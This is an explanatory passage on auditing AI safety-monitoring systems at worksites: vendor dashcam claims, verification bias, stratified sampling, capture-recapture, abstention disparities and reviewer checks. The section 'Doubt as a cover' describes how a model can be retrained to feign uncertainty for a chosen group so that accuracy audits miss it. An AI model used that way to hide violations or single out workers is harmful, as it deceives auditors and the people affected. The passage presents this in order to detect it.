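Sellers often describe a narrow result in broad terms. In 2023 Motive, the dashcam maker, paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to compare its camera with those of two rivals, Samsara and Lytx. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, Camden, Soccolich and colleagues (2023) had one driver perform six unsafe acts, such as texting or following too closely, on a test track in three kinds of light. Motive's camera was about 2.5 times as likely as Samsara's to sound an alert for a phone call, and 3.5 times as likely to sound one for texting with the phone in the lap.

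The test counted an alert as a success if it sounded when the driver did something unsafe, so a camera that alerted constantly would have had a perfect score. Camden and colleagues state that they didn't examine false alerts in depth, or assess safety benefits or whether any camera was better than another. They also learned afterwards that nobody had properly switched on the seatbelt alert in Samsara's device. They disclosed all this in their report, and the trouble came from how Motive used it.

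Motive advertised that its camera was three to four times more successful, accurate and fast than Samsara's at detecting unsafe driving. Samsara took the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrator ruled those statements "literally false", awarded damages and barred Motive from repeating them. FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle* reports that Motive has removed the study behind the claims from its website, and Motive's *AI Dashcam* page now carries a notice of the ruling. Motive's chief executive said that customers choose the camera after testing it in their own vehicles for months. Such tests are better evidence than the study, provided that customers also count false alarms.

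Nauto, another dashcam maker, had its camera tested at the same institute. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) measured how often and how quickly alerts appeared during tasks the sponsor chose. Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* reported that Nauto's in-cab alerts had a 100% success rate and that it ranked above the cameras from the 2023 test. Because the two tests took place at different times, that ranking is weaker evidence than a side-by-side comparison. A fleet can't learn from either result how often the alarm will sound when a driver is doing nothing wrong.

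Seeing Machines has better evidence for its claims, but its marketing still goes a little further than the data. The company's *World-Leading Driver Fatigue and Distraction Technology* says human intervention is scientifically proven to cut fatigue events by an additional 40% compared with alarms alone. In the Australian fleet, the reduction grew from 66% with alarms alone to 94% with human intervention added. That difference of 28 percentage points is about five sixths of the events that remained after the alarms. The 40% figure may come from dividing 28 by 66, which gives about 42%. The word "proven" is harder to defend, because the data come from one company and there was no comparison group.

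Seeing Machines (2020) told an Australian transport review that many commercial fatigue monitors had little or no scientific validation, which matched the regulator's view at the time. It added that a British laboratory had found its own product to be the only one validated in working drivers. Seeing Machines sells these monitors, so it had an obvious interest in making both claims.

Large numbers in a vendor's report don't measure safety. According to NZ Trucking's *Fatigue risk persists in commercial transport* (2025), a vendor's analysts verified more than three million risky driving events in about 60,000 vehicles over a year. This shows that the firm can run human review on a large scale, but not how many crashes the review prevented, since a fleet with more detections may have worse drivers, better cameras or stricter settings.

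A buyer can test most such claims by asking the vendor how many alerts the system raised on ordinary days when nothing was wrong, and how many hours of footage it covered on those days. A vendor with human reviewers already has these figures, because its staff reject false alarms every day.

### What the studies counted

None of the studies with published results described here shows a fall in injuries or crashes. They counted things that come earlier in the chain, and some left out the false alarms as well:

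| Evidence | What it counted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *MonitorVLM-v2*, live in a mine | Violations that people confirmed | No total of rejected alerts |
| Wu and colleagues, recorded mine video | Right and wrong verdicts on clips | 15% of harmless clips |
| Australian truck fleet | Fatigue events that the vendor's staff verified | Alarms sounded before the check, and the comparison left out the rejected ones |
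| Camden and colleagues, test track | Alerts during staged unsafe acts | No in-depth assessment |
| JPT, offshore site | A percentage fall in violations | No figure |

The system's effect on injuries is hard to measure because injuries are rare. Suppose the invented site's 200 workers have six injuries a year that the system might prevent, and the system halves them. The site would record about six injuries in the year before installation and three in the year after. Even if the system had no effect, nine injuries would split at least that favourably between the two years about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a real halving, the site would need about 45 injuries before installation and 23 after, or seven and a half years of records on each side.

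A single site can't run that study, but 30 similar sites could do it with three months of records on each side, or six months to cover more seasons. An insurer, a regulator or a large contractor could organise it and choose at random the order in which sites go live, so that the sites with the keenest managers don't all go first. Until someone does, a site should treat its observers' count of bare heads as its main result and record injuries without expecting to draw conclusions from them. Fewer bare heads should mean fewer head injuries if workers also wear their hats out of the cameras' view, so the observers should spend part of their time there.

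## Audit the cases flagged, deferred and left alone

After a trial ends, a site learns about its system mostly from the cases that reach a person. Reviewers see false alarms every day, but they won't see the violations the system missed unless someone looks for them. An audit therefore has to sample the cases the system left alone as well as those it flagged or deferred.

### Why checking only the flags hides misses

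Verification bias occurs when people establish the truth mainly for cases that a test has already flagged. Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called selective labels, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* explains. At the invented site, reviewers who check only a shift's 244 flags confirm 45 violations and find no misses, because missed violations aren't flagged. Recall then appears to be 100%, but it is really 90% because there were 50 violations. If a lens fogged over and the detector caught only 20 of the 50, recall would still appear to be 100%.

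*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of the correction. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But applying the disease rates found by biopsy to all 500 patients gives about 67 ill patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the scan detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

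When people find few misses, one more or one fewer can change the corrected figure a lot. If the doctors had found two ill patients with normal scans, the figure would be 77%, and if they had found only one, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. One missed case among the women examined would have cut that to 70%.

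The bias can also mislead regulators. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that judgements about whether a system meets the EU AI Act's accuracy requirement may be wrong if they rest only on observed outcomes. A vendor's accuracy figure needs to come with the number of cases the system passed that someone then checked.

### How little a small random sample shows

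Suppose an auditor checks 300 of the invented site's 9,756 passed cases, chosen at random, and finds no violations. With no violations in $n$ checks, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is about $3/n$, here 1%. At that rate, the detector would miss about 98 violations a shift and catch only 45 of 143, a recall of 31%.

There are actually 5 misses, so about six samples in seven would contain none of them. If the auditor found one, it would represent about 33 misses, and the estimated recall would fall from 100% to 58%.

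The auditor can get more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likelier. Each miss then counts for as many cases as it represents. Over 20 shifts at the invented site, 6,000 checks might give this result:

| Score of passed case | Passed | Checked | Misses found | Cases each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
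| 0.30 to 0.60 | 5,120 | 2,000 | 31 | 2.56 | 79 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Below 0.05 | 160,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 195,120 | 6,000 | 32 | | 94 |

The real total is 100 misses. If 80 of those scored above 0.30 and 16 between 0.05 and 0.30, the estimate's typical error is about 26. A plain random sample of 6,000 would contain about three misses and have a typical error of 56. It would need nearly five times as many labels to match the first estimate's typical error.

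*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used the same approach to check suspected duplicate people in face recognition data. The researchers inspected 10 cases in each of six score bands, then 20 more in each of the two bands closest to the threshold, and weighted each band's result by its size. They left out cases that nobody could judge. A worksite shouldn't leave out such cases without reporting them, because violations may be more common where the view is poor.

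Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a more refined version on six datasets. The method divides cases into groups and samples the most likely errors in each group more often. On handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On credit data, where errors were common, the gain was only 42%, and the method can fail to help when the scores predict errors poorly.

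Unreliable detector scores seriously weaken a safety audit. If an auditor samples 2,000 of the 160,000 lowest-scoring checks and finds no misses, there could still be up to 240 misses in that band, for example because the detector gives every worker in an unfamiliar hood a score near zero. The auditor should keep sampling the lowest band even after months of finding nothing there.

The auditor also has to examine passed cases as carefully as flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks better than it is when patients with positive results get a better follow-up test than the others. If reviewers spend two minutes on each flagged frame but only five seconds on each passed one, they will overlook some of the AI's misses.

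### Estimating what nobody saw

Two independent observers can give an estimate of what both missed. This is the capture–recapture method, which the Danish biologist Carl Petersen first used in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. If one source finds $n_1$ cases, another finds $n_2$, and both find $m$ of the same cases, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1\, n_2}{m}$$

In the four-month mine trial, *MonitorVLM-v2* found 89 confirmed violations, the inspectors found 32, and 25 were on both lists. The system therefore found 78% of the violations the inspectors found. If it found the same share of all violations, there were about 114 in total (89 × 32 / 25). The two lists contain 96 different violations, so both would have missed about 18. Because the counts are small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 46.

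The method worked well in a study of deaths at work in Norway in 2000–2003, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022). The labour inspectorate had registered 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. The researchers also found 246 deaths when they combined four registers. The exact match was partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate with the welfare agency gave an estimate of 265. The four registers may also have missed some deaths.

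*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the estimate. The sources must be independent, records of the same person must be matched correctly across sources, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a source, and the population must not change. The mine trial may not fully meet the first three.

The system and the inspectors watched the same ten cameras. If another 30 violations happened behind dust that hid them from every camera, the counts would still be 89, 32 and 25 and the estimate would still be 114, but the true total would be 144. More generally, a case that is hard for one source to detect is often hard for the other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that this kind of dependence makes the estimate too low and recommends using at least three sources.

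The chances of detection were also unequal, because the inspectors watched for only 18 hours a day. This doesn't distort the estimate if the system works equally well in the other six hours. But if a quarter of its 89 detections came from those hours and it caught only half of the violations then, the total would be about 130. Matching errors would also change the estimate, which would have been 142 if the researchers had recognised only 20 of the 25 shared violations as the same events.

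The Norwegian registers drew on different kinds of evidence, including employers' reports and death certificates, and a worksite should do the same. The invented site compares the system's flags with notes its observers take while walking the site. If they record 60 bare heads within view of a camera and the system flagged 48 of those, its recall is about 80%, with a plausible range of 68% to 89%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method needs only the number of cases each source found and the number both found, so the site can delete the individual records once it has matched them.

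### Measuring abstention

A system that abstains often can have a low error rate and still leave many violations unaddressed. An audit needs at least three measures: coverage (the share of cases the system decides), the error rate among decided cases, and the share of abstentions that a person could settle. To estimate the last, a reviewer judges a random sample of abstentions without seeing the model's score. The site should also count misses and false alarms separately.

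Averages can hide a lot, so the auditor should calculate each measure by group, shift and camera. In this invented shift, one crew works in a cold store and wears dark hoods:

| Group | Checks | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Abstentions a person could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main crew, daylight | 7,000 | 98% | 1.5% | 40% |
| Main crew, dusk | 2,000 | 90% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Cold-store crew | 1,000 | 70% | 6.0% | 80% |
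| Whole site | 10,000 | 94% | 2.0% | 53% |

The site's overall figures look good, but the system abstains on 30% of the cold-store crew's checks and makes more errors on the rest than for any other crew. Reviewers can settle most of those abstentions, so the images are clear enough and the model needs labelled examples of hoods. Reviewers can't settle most of the cases at dusk, so the site needs a lamp.

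Cases the system defers deserve more checking than cases it passes because real violations tend to be more concentrated among them. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up about 3% of the training data. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare class. This is useful if a person reviews the deferred cases, but if the system only logs them, many real violations are likely to go unreviewed.

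Figures for each group need care because small groups give noisy rates and a site may not know which group everyone belongs to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that demographic data can be missing more often for some groups than for others, which changes the disparities an audit reports. The invented site asks workers to volunteer this information for audits only, and each report gives the number of people it covers.

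### Why abstaining can widen gaps

Abstaining on doubtful cases usually makes a system's remaining answers more accurate on average, but the gain can go mostly to the people for whom it already worked. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this on five sets of photographs, X-rays and text. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another abstained on half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. When a model judged hair colour in photographs of faces, its accuracy on the worst group fell as it abstained more.

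This happens when a model relies on a shortcut. A model that looks for fluid around the lungs may instead learn to recognise the chest tubes doctors use to treat it. It is then confidently wrong about untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Abstention removes the model's doubtful answers for that group but leaves its confident mistakes. On a worksite, a model that associates high-visibility vests with helmets could make the same kind of error about a bareheaded worker in a vest.

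When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all groups. That training requires group labels, which a site may not have.

Changing the confidence signal is easier but less dependable. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three vision-language models on pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, using a threshold meant to give 80% coverage. When the signal was the margin between the top two answers, coverage for the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below average. Using the raw score of the top answer cut the gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

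Sahoo and colleagues also compared each signal with a margin they had mixed with random numbers. Random abstention treats groups equally, so adding noise also narrows the gap, but it causes more errors. A signal that does no better than added noise isn't worth adopting, and on the everyday objects the raw top answer did no better for one of the three models.

The gaps may be widest for groups that nobody thought to measure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that audits typically check only broad categories. Workers on the invented site can suggest groups to check, such as people who wear a particular hood or work a particular shift.

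### Doubt as a cover

An employer or vendor could also make the system uncertain on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without refusing them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a slow review that many will abandon. On a worksite, a manager could use the same method to have union organisers questioned constantly. A manager could also hide blocked fire exits by making the system uncertain about them, so that it logged them as undecided and never reported one.

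Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is technically easy. They retrained models to give nearly even probabilities for a chosen group while keeping the right answer slightly more probable than the others. In one test, they took a model that estimates age from photographs of faces and lowered its confidence only for white men. Accuracy stayed at about 57%, so an audit of accuracy would have missed the change. But the model was right much more often than its confidence implied, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.067 to 0.173.

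They propose that an auditor run the model on a reference set of labelled cases and look for score ranges where the scores are far too low. Targeting a small share of cases barely changes the average error. When they targeted 2% of the cases in a loan dataset, the average error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, while the error in the affected score range was 0.11. The auditor should therefore examine each score range separately and, on a worksite, each crew and hazard too.

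When a vendor refuses to hand over its model, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove that its model's calculation is correct without revealing the model. The method is fairly quick for small models but takes about 333 seconds per picture for the face model. Checking 500 clips at that speed would take 46 hours. An employer with enough bargaining power could instead insist on a contract that lets an auditor run clips through the installed system.

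The check fails if the reference set contains too few cases from the targeted group. Poor calibration can have innocent causes, so a bad result is a reason to investigate, not proof of intent. The invented site also compares the accuracy of the model's forced answers between crews. If those answers are right 95% of the time for one crew and 60% for everyone else, someone has to explain why the system reports uncertainty about that crew.

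A manager can abuse abstention without retraining a model, by changing one camera's threshold. A log of every settings change, including who made it and why, would expose this more reliably than any calibration test.

### Auditing the reviewers

Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of these images were. About 34% looked artificial in some way or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A reviewer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without searching properly, so the invented site plants old, genuine clips.

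Planted cases may also make reviewers better at the job. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a rare letter T among similar shapes. Students found more of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra cases with known answers and told the students the result each time. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, participants improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted more often. A reviewer who sees only planted hard-hat clips may therefore get no better at noticing an open machine guard, so the site plants clips for every rule.

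The site plants ten clips a shift, half of them showing violations, so a reviewer judges about 100 planted violations in 20 shifts. If they miss 10, their true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%.

A second reviewer also judges a random sample of cases without knowing the first reviewer's decision. The overall rate of agreement means little because most live cases are harmless. Two people who each upheld one case in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. The site therefore measures agreement on the cases the first reviewer upheld, where random reviewers would agree 10% of the time. If one case in ten is a real violation, two reviewers who each uphold 90% of real violations and 5% of harmless cases would agree about 62% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent.

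How often reviewers overrule the system is easy to count but hard to interpret. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each time a person overrides an AI decision, and to document how they sample cases and what error rate they will tolerate. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output. Their decisions could count as solely automated under the GDPR.

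Whether a given rate is suspicious depends on the cases. If a share $p$ of them are real violations, the site's reviewer should uphold about

$$0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

A careful reviewer would be expected to uphold 13.5% of live cases, where $p$ is 0.10, and 47.5% of possible file entries, where $p$ is 0.50. A reviewer who upholds half of the live cases is therefore probably copying the system, but one who upholds half of the possible file entries may be doing the job well.

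### Who audits, and with what records

The people who audit a system shouldn't have a stake in the results, which rules out the vendor, the reviewers and the managers whose areas it covers. At the invented site, a safety officer from outside production runs a monthly audit with a worker representative, and an outside auditor repeats part of it each year. The auditors draw the samples themselves. The EU directive on platform work similarly requires app companies to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

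Workers' complaints are useful evidence of mistaken flags, but they can't replace sampling because people rarely complain about violations the system missed.

Many systems log only the cases they flag, so auditors can't check for misses. For every check, the invented site logs the time, camera, score, action, reason for doubt, model version and thresholds in force. It also records the reviewer's answers before and after they see the model's verdict. For each sampled case, it records the probability of selection, which the auditor needs to reweight the results. The site keeps clips from only a random sample of passed checks, and the auditors must label them within the site's 30-day limit on footage.

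### When to change a threshold

The safety committee agrees in advance which results require action:

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| Estimated misses exceed 10% of violations for a group of cameras | Lower the passing threshold there at once, then reset it from newly labelled violations |
| Coverage for a crew, shift or camera is more than 10 points below the site's | Review its abstentions and find the cause before moving any threshold |
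| Forced answers are right on over 90% of a group's abstentions | Check the settings log, then recalibrate the scores |
| A reviewer misses more than 20% of planted violations | Retrain the reviewer and recalculate which cases to defer |
| New helmets, a moved camera or a new model version | Review everything from the affected cameras before it goes on file, until new labels confirm the thresholds |

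Thresholds can need to change even when the detector hasn't. With a reviewer who misses 10% of violations, the site defers warnings with probabilities between 0.043 and 0.35. If the audit shows that the reviewer misses 20%, the range at the same costs becomes 0.048 to 0.24, and the system should flag more cases without asking the reviewer.

Software can also adjust the threshold continuously. In the method of Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, a person checks every decision whose confidence is below a threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. Each error that a random check finds raises the threshold, so people check more. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If $\alpha$ is the target share of errors that escape checking, $\eta$ the size of the adjustments and $n$ the expected number of errors so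 far, the expected share that escapes differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

Unlike the limits on misses that a site sets from old violations, this bound holds however conditions change. But it assumes that the person checking is always right, and it takes a long time to become useful when errors are rare. On the invented site, the errors would be violations that the model would pass, about 5 a shift. With random checks on 5% of confident passes and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound reaches 5 percentage points after 480 shifts. But with a 10% target, a single miss found by a random check would raise the threshold by 0.17, enough to send the reviewer far too many cases. With $\eta = 0.001$, the increase is a manageable 0.017, but the bound takes about 4,080 shifts to reach the same level.

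The invented site therefore keeps the random checks and lets the committee set the threshold. It tests each new threshold on cases that were not used to choose it.
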